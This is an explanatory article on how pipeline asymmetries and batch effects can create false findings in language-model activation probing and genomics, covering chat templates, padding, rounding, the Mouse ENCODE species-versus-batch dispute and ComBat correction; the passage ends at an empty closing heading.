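# Pipeline asymmetries and batch effects in activation analysis

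## What batch effects are and where they enter an activation pipeline

A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of measurements that comes from how the measurements were made, not from the property under study. The term comes from genomics, where laboratories process samples in groups, on different days or with different suppliers, and each group has its own distortion.

Activation analysis has the same problem. It records the numbers a neural network computes internally and uses them to draw conclusions about what the network represents, such as whether it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The recorded numbers depend on the input text, but also on how the researcher formatted the text, how the software grouped and rounded the computation, and which numbers the researcher kept. A pipeline asymmetry is a step that differs between the conditions being compared.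 Part of the measured difference may then come from the pipeline, and the researcher can't identify that part from the numbers alone.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each component takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. For this reason, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the running total, called the residual stream, as a shared channel between components. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of eight tokens yields 256 activations, or about a million numbers.

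Researchers commonly summarize activations with a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 labelled prompts to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. A linear probe computes the score w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is an offset. Here, a high score means "unsafe". Moving x at right angles to w doesn't change the score. A simpler tool is the difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation for the unsafe prompts minus the average for the safe prompts.

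Neither tool shows why two sets of activations differ. According to *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the subtraction requires no human judgement and captures "whatever linear signal best separates the two conditions". This is convenient when the prompts differ only in harmfulness. But if every unsafe prompt also ended in a formatting marker that the safe prompts lacked, the resulting direction would also contain the marker's effect.

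### Two meanings of "batch"

In machine learning, a batch is a set of inputs that a model processes together in one pass. *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* (Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur, 2016) describes batches in genomics as groups of observations that differ in when, where or under what conditions they were measured. Here, *compute batch* means the set of prompts in one pass, and *processing batch* means a group of measurements that share technical conditions. One processing batch, such as a single extraction run over a dataset, may contain thousands of compute batches. Compute batch size is itself a technical condition, so prompts that ran in fours and prompts that ran in pairs belong to different processing batches.

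A batch effect is a difference between processing batches, and careful work does not reliably prevent it. In *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016) report that batch effects accounted for as much as 40% of the variance in their own gene-expression studies, even though they kept the laboratory, operator and reagents constant. They compare the distortion to a watermark on a print, because it shifts some genes a lot and others hardly at all, so a uniform adjustment cannot remove it. A technical shift in activations can likewise have a different size in each of the 4,096 coordinates.

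### One prompt through the pipeline

Tsatsos trained the probes on the XSTest prompt set. It contains the question "How can I kill a Python process?", which is labeled "safe", and an unsafe counterpart, "How can I kill a person?" Suppose a researcher wants to compare the activations of the safe and unsafe prompts.

Batch effects can first enter through the choice of source dataset. XSTest uses the same alarming words in its harmful and harmless prompts, and the same team wrote both. A researcher who instead took harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another would also be comparing two groups of writers, with their own topics, prompt lengths and phrasing. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study in which Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious requests relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words, and that simple word counts matched the probes' performance.

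The chat template is applied next. It wraps the question in control tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows two chat models built from the same base model whose templates use entirely different markers. An optional setting adds tokens that open the assistant's reply. If the researcher turns this setting on for the unsafe prompts only, the safe prompts end with the marker that closes the user's message, while the unsafe ones end with the tokens that open the reply. Tsatsos avoided the issue by feeding raw text to every model, so that a base model and its successors received identical tokens, but this meant the chat models ran outside their normal format.

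The tokenizer then converts the text into numbered tokens, and some tokenizers add a start token at the front. Templates normally include the special tokens already, so Hugging Face warns that formatting the text first and tokenizing it later with default settings can duplicate them. If one script formats and tokenizes the safe prompts in a single call, and another does the two steps separately for the unsafe prompts, the safe prompts can end up with one start token and the unsafe prompts with two.

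Prompts in the same compute batch must have equal length. In an example from Hugging Face's *Glossary*, a sentence of 8 tokens shares a compute batch with one of 19, so the software adds 11 padding tokens to the shorter sentence. It also supplies an attention mask, with ones for real tokens and zeros for padding, which excludes the padding from the model's computation. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein et al., 2025) points out that implementation errors can still let padding influence the result. If the unsafe prompts are shorter, they receive more padding, so a fault in the mask affects them more.

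The size of the compute batch also matters, because many routines on graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the shape of the batch, and the order affects the rounding (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) ran four prompts at a time for the main data on the smaller models and two at a time for the additional test sets. This did no visible harm to the design, because Lu ranked the two classes of answers against each other within each dataset, where both had the same batch size. If one class had been run in fours and the other in pairs, rounding could have introduced a difference between the classes.

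Rounding also depends on the number format. Lu computed in bf16 and stored the results in fp16. Both are 16-bit formats, but bf16 covers a wider range and rounds more coarsely. Tsatsos held the largest models' weights in 4 bits to fit them into memory, and the other models' weights in 16. Comparing a 4-bit model with a 16-bit model would mix the effect of the format with any difference between the models. Tsatsos compared each model only with relatives in the same format.

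The researcher must pick a layer and a token position. In the software that Tsatsos used, the first entry of the returned list is the input to the first layer, and the last entry has gone through an extra normalisation. If two scripts start counting from different points, they will compare neighbouring layers under the same number. Many analyses use the last token because each position in models of this kind has access only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this reason. But the last token of the Python question is its question mark when the model receives raw text, and a formatting token when a template wraps the question.

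Pooling reduces the activations of several tokens to one vector. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the last token by default and, for one model, adds a score averaged over all prompt tokens. An average can also include positions that should be excluded, such as padding. If a script didn't exclude padding in the example with 8 and 19 tokens, eleven of the nineteen vectors averaged for the short sentence would be padding, while the long sentence's average would contain none.

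Finally, the researcher saves the result, often for use months later. Lu's files include an index with the question, response, labels, token count and prompt fingerprint for every row, so that a later user can check what each row is. An asymmetry arises at this step when someone compares new activations with an old file made by different code. A stored activation's extraction configuration is the full set of choices behind it, from model version to token position. Even careful authors lose parts of this record. Tsatsos checked the layer numbering in version 5.19.0 of the model library, but the original runs did not use a fixed version, and the same service later reported 5.20.1.

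### The additive model and three designs

A simple equation shows what these asymmetries do to a comparison:

measurement = baseline + condition effect + processing-batch effect + noise

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, base their analysis of gene-expression data on this model. Each term is a single number for a probe score and a vector for a whole activation. The model doesn't account for processing batches that stretch the measurements as well as shift them, or that affect one condition more than the other. Harrar and Shaham (2026), in *Revisiting batch effect correction*, use a more general model, in which the measurement can be any invertible function of the biological state and the batch, but they assume that state and batch are statistically independent. Whether that assumption holds depends on the design of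 the study, and the additive model is enough to show why.

In this invented example, the baseline is 10, condition B truly adds 1 compared with condition A, and processing batch 2 adds 4 compared with batch 1. Each condition has 100 prompts, and only their split between the two batches changes.

| Design | A: prompts in batch 1 / batch 2 | B: prompts in batch 1 / batch 2 | Mean of A | Mean of B | Raw difference | Difference within processing batches | Effective sample size |
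|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Unbalanced | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 32 |
| Completely confounded | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | cannot be computed | 0 |

The raw difference equals the condition effect plus the batch shift times the imbalance, where the imbalance is the share of B in processing batch 2 minus the share of A in that batch. In a balanced design the imbalance is zero, so the shift cancels. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* derives the same result for regression, showing that the estimated group effect in a balanced design is identical with or without a batch term. In the unbalanced design the imbalance is 0.6, so 2.4 of the measured 3.4 comes from the batch shift. The condition effect can still be recovered because both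 processing batches contain both conditions, and comparing A with B within either batch gives 1.

Recovering the condition effect from an unbalanced design reduces precision, as the last column shows. Nygaard and colleagues show that each processing batch contributes 1/(1/n_A + 1/n_B) to the comparison, where n_A and n_B are its numbers of samples from the two conditions. The variance of the estimated condition effect is the noise variance divided by the sum of these contributions, which is 50 in the balanced design and 32 in the unbalanced one. Under complete confounding, every processing batch lacks one of the conditions, so the sum is zero regardless of the number of prompts. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the total difference of 5, which could be a condition effect of 1 plus a batch shift of 4, an effect of 5 with no shift, or no effect with a shift of 5. Separating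 the effect from the shift requires information from outside the design, such as technical replicates, which are the same prompts measured again in the other processing batch.

*Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* traces the remedy for batch effects to principles that the statistician R. A. Fisher set out in 1935: replication, randomization and blocking. Blocking means spreading the conditions evenly over the groups that share technical circumstances.

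The same algebra applies when the confounder is not technical. Lu models an activation as the sum of an effect of whether the answer is correct, an effect of whether the model judges it correct, their interaction, and noise. Correctness and self-judgement usually agree, so the standard contrast between correct and incorrect answers mixes the two effects. Lu therefore collected correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, which fills the empty cells of the confounded table. On those answers, a direction fitted on correctness labels alone followed the model's self-judgement in all eight comparisons across subject areas.

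### Noise, lost power and false findings

Many technical differences do nothing worse than add a little noise. Tiny rounding differences that fall on both conditions alike are of this kind.

Larger batch effects can hide a real effect even in a balanced design. In the invented example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and each condition has 20 prompts, ten in each processing batch. An analysis with a term for the processing batch finds a difference about 3.2 times its standard error. If the researcher leaves the term out, the shift of 4 counts as scatter within each condition and the ratio falls to about 1.4, below the usual threshold of roughly 2, so the test misses the effect.

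Espín-Pérez, Portier and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of statistical methods and the use of quality control samples*, measured both this loss and the more serious error. They took real gene-expression data for 251 people in 14 processing batches, added a simulated treatment effect to 500 genes, and gave each batch a random shift. When the treatment was spread randomly over the batches and the effect size was 0.5, an analysis that ignored the batches found 167 of the 500 genes on average, while one that modelled them found all 500. The researchers then sorted 80% of the samples so that treatment and batch went together. Ignoring the batches then produced 7,358 false positives, compared with 76 when they were modelled. Even with random assignment, ignoring the batches raised the false positives from about 65 to 557, probably because random assignment balances a design only on average.

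*Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* (Buhule, Minster and colleagues, 2014) shows how convincing such an error can look. The team compared chemical marks on the DNA of 46 obese and 46 lean Samoan men at some 469,500 sites. They had put the two groups on separate chips, and 25,650 sites appeared to differ. After submitting an abstract to a conference, they became concerned about the layout and repeated the study with 92 other men from the same population, balanced across the chips. This time no sites differed. Correction with ComBat, a method that estimates and removes batch shifts, did not make the two studies agree. The repeat leaves little reason to believe the original 25,650 differences were real, though 92 men give limited power, so it does not prove that obesity leaves no marks.

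A technical difference can produce a false finding of this sort only if it is aligned with the label, meaning that one class receives more of it than the other. The analysis must also be sensitive to it. For a probe with fixed weights w, a technical shift g changes the score by w·g, so a shift at right angles to w has no effect on the score, however large it is.

That protection disappears when the researcher trains the probe on the confounded data, because training fits the probe to whatever separates the classes, including the shift. Even a small shift in each coordinate can be enough to separate them. Suppose the asymmetry moves each of 4,096 coordinates by a tenth of its standard deviation. A detector that used one coordinate would reach an AUROC (the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.53, barely above the chance level of 0.5. If the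 noise in the coordinates were independent, the best linear combination of all of them would separate the classes by 6.4 standard deviations, giving an AUROC of practically 1. The gain is smaller in practice, because real coordinates are correlated and a probe has to learn its weights from a limited number of prompts, but combining coordinates can still separate the classes better than using one.

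Testing on held-out prompts cannot rule out a batch effect if those prompts went through the same asymmetric pipeline, because they carry the same shift. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* takes an AUROC of 1.000 to mean that the model's internal state already encodes the distinction between two conditions. Perfect separation shows that the recorded activations differ, but if template and condition are completely confounded, the difference could come from the template.

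## Mouse ENCODE: species differences confounded with sequencing batch

In 2014 the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, which catalogues the functional parts of the mouse genome, published a comparison of gene expression, or how active each gene is, in human and mouse organs. RNA sequencing measures expression by counting fragments of the RNA that cells copy from each gene. Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the transcriptional landscapes between human and mouse tissues*, reported that many sets of genes had more similar expression across different tissues of one species than in the same tissue across species. Madhusoodanan, in *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?*, gives the example of a mouse heart whose gene expression was more like a mouse brain's or liver's than a human heart's.

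Most earlier studies had found the opposite. Lin and colleagues suggested that this was because those studies had concentrated on a few specialized tissues with unusually many tissue-specific genes. Their result also mattered outside the field, because researchers use mice as stand-ins for humans, assuming that a mouse liver works much like a human one.

The apparent species difference might instead have come from how the samples were measured. Irizarry (2015), in *Is it species or is it batch?*, recalls a 2005 study that had reached the same conclusion using microarrays, chips that measure thousands of genes at once. That study had used one type of chip for human samples and another for mouse samples, and two follow-up papers traced the apparent species difference to the chips. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that in the older public data, different laboratories had measured the two species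 at different times, so they relied on new data from 13 tissues of each species, which one laboratory had prepared with one protocol.

### Rebuilding the design from the raw files

The consortium's papers did not describe how the laboratory had distributed the 26 samples over its sequencing machines. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, worked it out from the raw files, using the identifier that a sequencer attaches to every fragment it reads. One identifier in the mouse pancreas file begins D4LHBFN1:276:C2HKJACXX:4, which gives the machine, the run number, the flowcell (the glass slide that holds the samples) and the lane on that slide.

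The identifiers revealed five processing batches on four sequencers. The labels in this table are for convenience.

| Processing batch | Species | Tissues | Sequencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | human only | first group | A |
| H2 | human only | second group | A, same run and flowcell as H1, different lane |
| M1 | mouse only | nearly the same as H1 | B |
| M2 | mouse only | nearly the same as H2 | C |
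| Mixed | human and mouse | remaining samples | D |

In the additive model, comparing H1 with M1 or H2 with M2 gives the species effect plus that pair's own unknown batch difference. The mixed batch is the only one in which human and mouse samples went through the same lane of the same run, so any estimate that separates species from batch depends on it.

This makes the estimate very imprecise, because a batch with only one species contributes nothing to the comparison under the formula of Nygaard and colleagues. A balanced layout of 13 human and 13 mouse samples would have had an effective sample size of 6.5. If the mixed batch held, say, two samples of each species, the effective size would be 1, and the standard error of the species effect would be about 2.5 times as large as in the balanced layout. If the human and mouse samples in the mixed batch came from different organs, the analyst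 would also have to estimate the differences between those organs from the other batches.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man considered, but did not pursue, a model that would use the fact that there are five batches but only two species. Differences between batches of the same species might indicate how large batch effects usually are, and the analyst could then check whether the species difference is larger. But H1 and H2 shared a run and a flowcell, so the difference between them may be unusually small, while M1 and M2 ran on separate machines.

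A batch effect that is small in every gene can still dominate a clustering. Clustering groups samples by distance, and Irizarry points out that the squared batch differences add up over genes. Suppose two tissues differ by 2 units in 500 genes, while a batch effect shifts 10,000 genes by half a unit each. The tissue difference contributes 500 × 4 = 2,000 to the squared distance, and the batch effect contributes 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500. Two hearts from different batches would be further apart than a heart and a liver from the same batch.

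### The reanalysis

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first repeated the original analysis on 14,744 genes with a single counterpart in the other species. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the samples vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The samples separated mostly by species, as Lin and colleagues had reported.

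They then applied ComBat to normalized data for 10,309 genes, using a model with terms for batch, species and tissue. After this correction, the first principal component to separate the species was the sixth, which accounted for 6% of the variance, compared with 56% for the first five together. A map of the correlations between samples showed considerable grouping by tissue.

Besides correcting for batch, the second analysis dropped weakly expressed and mitochondrial genes, used different counts and adjusted for the chemical composition of each gene. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man checked several of these changes separately, and only the batch correction had a drastic effect. They admitted that most of their choices slightly favoured clustering by tissue, and that they found this pattern more intuitive and would have accepted most reasonable choices that supported it. However, they compared corrected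 and uncorrected data using the same clustering and plotting choices.

The 6% is not a reliable estimate of the true species effect, because the species and batch differences were combined and the correction had only the mixed batch to separate them. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man say that they removed most of the species effect along with the batch effect, which is why they called the consortium's conclusion "unwarranted, not wrong".

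In *A graph-based algorithm for RNA-seq data normalization*, Tran, Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) found that the outcome of batch correction depends on whether the counts are normalized first. They ran ComBat on the same 26 samples with the same five batches. When they corrected the raw counts, the samples grouped mostly by species. When they first normalized the counts, rescaling each sample to make the totals comparable, the samples grouped mostly by tissue with all five normalization methods they tried. They concluded that normalization helps batch correction. That may well be right, but it assumes the samples should group by tissue, which these data can't establish.

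### The authors' reply and the reviewers

Gilad had first made the criticism on Twitter in April 2015. According to Vence, in *Week in Review*, Michael Snyder, a co-author of the original paper, was not convinced that the reanalysis affected his team's results and objected to the choice of forum. Shin Lin, the paper's first author, responded to the criticism by repeating a small version of the experiment in which lane and machine no longer coincided with species. The samples still grouped by species, which Irizarry took as evidence that lane and machine do not explain the original pattern.

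The repeat was a good test of the sequencing step only. The team sequenced its existing libraries (the prepared RNA that goes into the machine) again, so any differences in how the laboratory had obtained and prepared the human and mouse tissue remained. The reviews published with Gilad and Mizrahi-Man's article list signs of such differences. Mick Watson noted that the human samples contained many reads from ribosomal RNA, which the preparation method should have excluded, and that mitochondrial genes appeared active in only one of the species. Lior Pachter added that, apart from ovaries and testes, the human tissues came from males and the mouse tissues from females, so sex, a biological variable, coincided with species just as the sequencing batch had.

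Gilad saw the repeat as an admission that the first design was flawed. He also argued that the consortium had to rule out the technical explanation, and that its critics did not have to prove it. This seems fair, since only the consortium had the samples and laboratory records.

The reviewers mostly agreed that batch correction could not fix the original data. Michael Eisen wrote that when batch and species coincide completely, correcting for batch will inevitably remove the species signal. He accepted the ComBat analysis as an illustration of the problem but not as a result. Irizarry, the only one of the four reviewers to approve the article with reservations, saw no reason to apply ComBat. Gilad agreed in his reply that correction was "futile" with this design. Eisen's "inevitably" is slightly too strong here, because one batch contained both species and Tran and colleagues still found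 grouping by species after correcting raw counts. But an analyst cannot determine from either outcome which part of the difference is biological.

Irizarry proposed a more modest test, which compares the two machines using only mouse samples and the two lanes using only human samples. Large machine or lane effects should show up in these comparisons and would give a lower bound on the batch effect. But each species contributed only one sample per tissue, so the two mouse batches contained different tissues, and a separation between them could reflect the tissues. Finding no separation would be more informative, though it would not exclude a large difference between the machines used for mice and the one used for humans.

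Other data bear on the separate question of whether gene expression really groups by species. *Multi‐Layer Transcriptomic Comparison Across Human, Pig, and Mouse* covers more than 16,000 samples from 15 tissues and finds that they group primarily by tissue. But a forum post about work with Jake Musser, *the species signal in transcriptome comparisons*, argues that grouping by species can be real, since different cell types in a species will come to have similar expression patterns if they evolve together. The larger dataset makes it unlikely that species generally matters more than tissue, but it cannot show what produced the pattern in the consortium's 26 samples.

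### Population differences and processing dates

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man mention a similar dispute about human populations. In 2007 Spielman and colleagues reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in expression between people of European and Asian descent. The same year, Akey and colleagues objected that the laboratory had processed the two populations' samples largely at different times. Irizarry and his co-authors re-examined the data in a 2010 review of batch effects and found that the first principal component had an association of 0.92 with processing date and 0.67 with population, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found more differences between two processing dates within a single population than between the populations. This leaves little basis for the figure of 1,097 genes, though the populations may still differ in expression.

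### How genomics looks for batch effects

The same review examined nine datasets from several measurement technologies. The share of measured variables associated with processing date or processing group ranged from 32% to 99.5%. These results show that new technology had not eliminated batch effects. The range does not estimate how common they are, because the datasets were not a random sample and three came from studies already known to have batch problems.

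The simplest check is to plot the samples along their first principal components and colour each point by batch. If the colours separate, batch is among the largest sources of variation. The check should come both before and after normalization. In bladder cancer data that the review discusses, normalization made the samples' overall distributions look alike, but the healthy samples still clustered perfectly by processing date because batch effects on individual genes remained.

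A plot that shows no batch effect is weaker evidence than one that does. In the corrected Mouse ENCODE data, species appeared only in the sixth component, so a plot of the first two would have missed it. An analyst also needs to know which variables to colour the points by. *Why Is There a Lack of Consensus on Molecular Subgroups of Glioblastoma?* describes a careful check of 340 brain tumour samples. The researchers selected samples with similar tissue size and RNA quality, then held either the hospital or the processing batch constant and varied the other. They saw no gross clustering by either, but they could match the samples only on the technical details that the collection had recorded.

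Variance decomposition estimates how much of each gene's variance each factor explains. When factors overlap, some of the variance can't be attributed to either one alone. In an invented example, species by itself explains 40% of a gene's variance, batch by itself explains 45%, and the two together explain 48%. Species then adds only 3 points to what batch explains, batch adds 8 to what species explains, and the remaining 37 could belong to either. A program that assigns variance in order would credit those 37 points to whichever factor the analyst entered first.

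In the extreme case, a study of blood serum seemed to distinguish ovarian cancer from other conditions, but diagnosis and processing group coincided completely in the data that the 2010 review examined. The reviewers found that 51.7% of the variables were associated with processing group and the same share with diagnosis, because the two labels sorted the samples identically. The published results had already led to a diagnostic test, which the US Food and Drug Administration blocked pending further validation.

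Another approach is to train a classifier to predict the batch. Like a probe, it can combine many small shifts. The analyst has to test it on held-out samples, because with 26 samples and 10,000 genes a linear classifier can fit almost any labels. High accuracy is also ambiguous if batch and condition overlap, since a classifier that distinguishes H1 from M1 may be detecting the sequencer or the species. The prediction is only informative among samples of the same condition, and even then another variable such as tissue may differ between batches, as with the two mouse batches.

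A linear classifier can also miss batch effects that do not shift the averages. In the population data, the 2010 review rescaled every gene to mean 0 and variance 1 within each processing year. Among pairs of genes with a significant correlation in two different years, the correlation then changed sign between years far more often than when samples were assigned to years at random. Matching each gene's mean and variance across years therefore did not make the batches equivalent.

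Technical replicates give more direct evidence. Harrar and Shaham note that identical blood samples can yield substantially different distributions when laboratories analyse them in separate batches. But a replicate tests only the steps it repeats. Lin's second sequencing run changed the lane and the machine but used the same tissue preparation. To test the preparation too, the team would have had to start again from tissue.

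In a negative control, the analyst knows in advance that the true difference is zero. Speed (2014), in lecture slides on normalization, gives the example of microarrays that measure two samples together using different dyes. If both samples are the same material, any difference between them comes from the measurement. Such a control can miss problems that affect only some kinds of sample. Comparing a human sample with itself, for example, would not reveal a bias caused by differences in length or sequence between human and mouse genes. Irizarry raises the possibility of such a bias in RNA sequencing, and changing how samples are distributed over lanes would not remove it.

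All of these methods need either a recorded batch or a deliberate extra measurement, but the relevant condition is often unrecorded. In DNA sequencing data from the 1000 Genomes Project, the 2010 review found that 32% of the variables were associated with processing date, but 73% were associated with the second principal component. Only 17% were associated with the biological outcome, so biology did not explain the gap, and some other technical factor was probably responsible.

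Surrogate variable analysis estimates such unknown factors from the data. It first fits the known condition to each gene, then searches the residuals for patterns shared by many genes. Each shared pattern is taken as a hidden factor, which the analyst adds to the model of the condition effect. The hidden factor may be a batch, but it may also be real biology that nobody recorded, such as the sex of the donors, so removing it can be harmful. If the hidden factor coincides with the condition, the first fit absorbs it and the residuals contain no trace of it.

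## ComBat and how batch correction can create false differences

ComBat, which Gilad and Mizrahi-Man applied to the Mouse ENCODE data, is one of the most widely used batch corrections in genomics. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced it in 2007, and other fields have since adopted it. In *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025), Jodoin, Edde and colleagues describe it as the standard way to combine brain-scan measurements from several sites.

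ComBat returns data that appear to come from a single processing batch, but its estimates of the batch effects contain errors. If one batch holds mostly condition A and another mostly condition B, an error in either batch's estimated effect shifts one condition more than the other. An analyst who treats the corrected data as free of batch effects may then report a difference that the correction created.

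### How ComBat works

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic designed ComBat for small batches. According to the abstract on Boston University's page *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, earlier methods needed more than 25 samples per batch, and most microarray studies had far fewer.

The model extends the additive one by letting each batch stretch or compress the noise as well as shift the measurements. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, write it for each gene as

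y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here y is the measurement of one sample, α is the gene's overall level, Xβ is the effect of the sample's condition, and ε is noise with standard deviation σ. The batch adds a shift γ and multiplies the noise by δ, and both values are specific to each gene in each batch. A δ of 1.2 means the noise is 20% larger than usual.

ComBat starts by putting all genes on a common scale. A least-squares fit estimates α, β and γ together. Adding a constant to every γ and subtracting it from α would change nothing, so the fit needs a constraint. *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* gives it: a gene's shifts, weighted by batch size, must add up to zero. The spread of what the fit leaves over provides the estimate of σ. ComBat then computes

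z = (y − α − Xβ) / σ

This removes the gene's level and the condition effect but leaves the batch effect. Shifts are now comparable across genes, because a shift of 1 means one standard deviation for every gene.

Next, ComBat computes the mean and variance of z for each gene within each batch. These are raw estimates of the shift and the squared scale. In a study of 10,000 genes, each batch has 10,000 raw shifts and 10,000 raw squared scales. ComBat uses them to fit two prior distributions, which describe how large the shifts and scales in that batch usually are. The prior for the shifts is a normal distribution with the same mean μ and variance τ² as the raw shifts. The prior for the squared scales is an inverse gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. ComBat chooses its parameters, λ and θ, so that its mean and variance match those of the raw squared scales. Statisticians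 call this approach empirical Bayes because it estimates the priors from the data.

ComBat then pulls each raw estimate towards its prior. For a batch of n samples and a gene with raw shift γ̂, the new estimates are

γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ*²μ) / (nτ² + δ*²)

δ*² = (θ + ½ Σ(z − γ*)²) / (n/2 + λ − 1)

where the sum runs over the samples in the batch. Each formula contains the result of the other, so the software alternates between them until the values settle. The corrected measurement is

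y* = (σ/δ*)(z − γ*) + α + Xβ

In an invented example, a batch has four samples and one gene has a raw shift of 2.0. The average shift over all genes is 0.5, τ² is 0.5 and δ* is 1. The new estimate of the gene's shift is (4 × 0.5 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.5) / (4 × 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, between its raw shift and the average. Suppose the gene's level is 8, its σ is 0.5 and the condition has no effect. A sample that measured 9.2 has a z of 2.4, and its corrected value is 8 + 0.5 × (2.4 − 1.5) = 8.45. With 40 samples and the same prior, the estimated shift would be 1.93, determined almost entirely by the gene's own data.

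Sharing information across genes helps with small batches because the mean of four samples is unreliable. An error in one sample moves the mean by a quarter of that error. The other genes went through the same laboratory run, so their shifts show what is typical for that run. A raw shift far from the typical one is probably partly due to chance, so pulling it toward the typical shift usually makes it more accurate. If the shifts vary a lot from gene to gene, τ² is large and the pull is weak.

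The prior's pull on the scale estimates is harder to remove. Jodoin and colleagues found that a poor prior still distorts these estimates in groups of more than about 100 people. One likely reason is that larger batches make the raw scale estimates less noisy, and therefore more alike, which narrows the fitted prior. A narrower prior has a stronger pull, which offsets part of the benefit of the extra data.

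Jodoin and colleagues also point out that the model requires the condition effect to be the same in every batch. A scanner that multiplies every measurement by 1.5 turns a true difference of 2 between two groups into 3. ComBat rescales only the noise around the fitted values, so it does not fully undo this increase.

ComBat also has a more practical problem. It aligns the batches to an average over all samples, so adding a batch and rerunning it changes the corrected values of the old samples. Zhang and colleagues note that this can change which genes are selected for a diagnostic test. Their modified version adjusts the other batches to a fixed reference batch, so a classifier trained on the reference batch stays valid as new data arrive. They also offer a version that corrects only the shifts, for data in which the spread differs for real reasons, such as when a study combines uniform cell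 cultures with patient samples.

### Subtracting batch means and preserving group differences

The simplest correction subtracts each batch's mean from its samples. It works in a balanced design but shrinks real differences in an unbalanced one. In the earlier invented example with an 80/20 split, the batch means are 10.2 and 14.8. Condition B truly adds 1, but after subtraction the conditions differ by only 0.64. Each batch's mean contains part of the condition effect, so subtracting the mean removes that part too.

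With three or more groups, subtracting batch means can even create a false difference. Nygaard and colleagues simulated two groups with the same true mean and a third with a lower one, with all three spread unevenly over two batches. A batch with many samples from the low group has a low mean, so subtracting that mean leaves the batch's other samples too high relative to the other batch. If one of the two equal groups has more samples in that batch, its corrected mean ends up higher than the other's.

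The usual fix is to estimate the group differences and the batch effects together, in a two-way analysis of variance, and subtract only the batch effects. The estimates then come from comparisons within batches, so the corrected data in the example would show the true difference of 1 on average. ComBat works similarly when the analyst supplies the condition labels, but also adjusts the scales and shrinks the estimates.

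This removes the bias but leaves the estimation error. If γ̂ is the estimated shift of a batch, every corrected value in that batch is off by the same amount, γ − γ̂. In a balanced design, this error affects both groups equally and cancels in the comparison. Nygaard and colleagues show that in an unbalanced design, the difference between two groups also includes each batch's estimation error times the difference between the fractions of the two groups' samples in that batch, summed over batches. They describe this as a new batch effect that replaces the old one. It is usually smaller, but it can be larger if the original effect was slight.

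### A worked example with twelve samples

One design that Nygaard and colleagues tested has two batches with opposite imbalances. With 12 samples, batch 1 contains one sample from group A and five from group B, and batch 2 contains five from A and one from B.

Suppose there is no real group difference and no batch effect, and every sample measures 0 except the single A sample in batch 1, which measures 2 by chance. A exceeds B by 2 in batch 1 and by 0 in batch 2, so the two-way analysis estimates a group difference of 1. It also estimates that batch 2 is 1 unit lower than batch 1, so the correction raises all six samples in batch 2 by 1. One outlier has therefore shifted five of the six A samples to 1, while the five B samples in batch 1 remain at 0. Without the correction, the outlier would have produced a group difference of only 0.33.

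The precision of the two-way estimate depends on the effective sample size, the sum of 1/(1/n_A + 1/n_B) over the batches, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of samples from each group in a batch. This is because the difference between the group means in one batch has variance σ²(1/n_A + 1/n_B), and the most precise combination weights each batch by the inverse of its variance. An analyst who ignores the batches after correction instead uses the nominal sample size, 1/(1/N_A + 1/N_B), where N_A and N_B are the totals across batches. The nominal size is never smaller than the effective size, and the two are equal only if every batch contains the groups in the same proportions.

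Here each batch contributes 1/(1/1 + 1/5) = 0.83, so the effective sample size is 1.67. The nominal size is 1/(1/6 + 1/6) = 3. The test therefore understates the variance by a factor of 1.8 and the standard error by a factor of 1.34. A result that appears 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% threshold, is actually 1.46 standard errors away. Under a normal approximation, chance produces a result at least that large about 14% of the time. With so few samples, the correction also uses up a degree of freedom that the later test ignores, which raises the rate to about 15%.

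The relative error grows at stricter thresholds. A test at the 1% level gives a false positive about 5.5% of the time, and a test at the 0.1% level does so about 1.4% of the time, which is 14 times the intended rate. Studies of thousands of genes are affected most because they depend on strict thresholds.

Adding samples does not help if the proportions stay the same. With 1,200 samples, the effective size is 167 and the nominal size is 300, so the factor is still 1.8. If the correction used all the data, testing on held-out samples does not expose the problem either, because they carry the same error as the training samples.

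### Random numbers and a drug comparison

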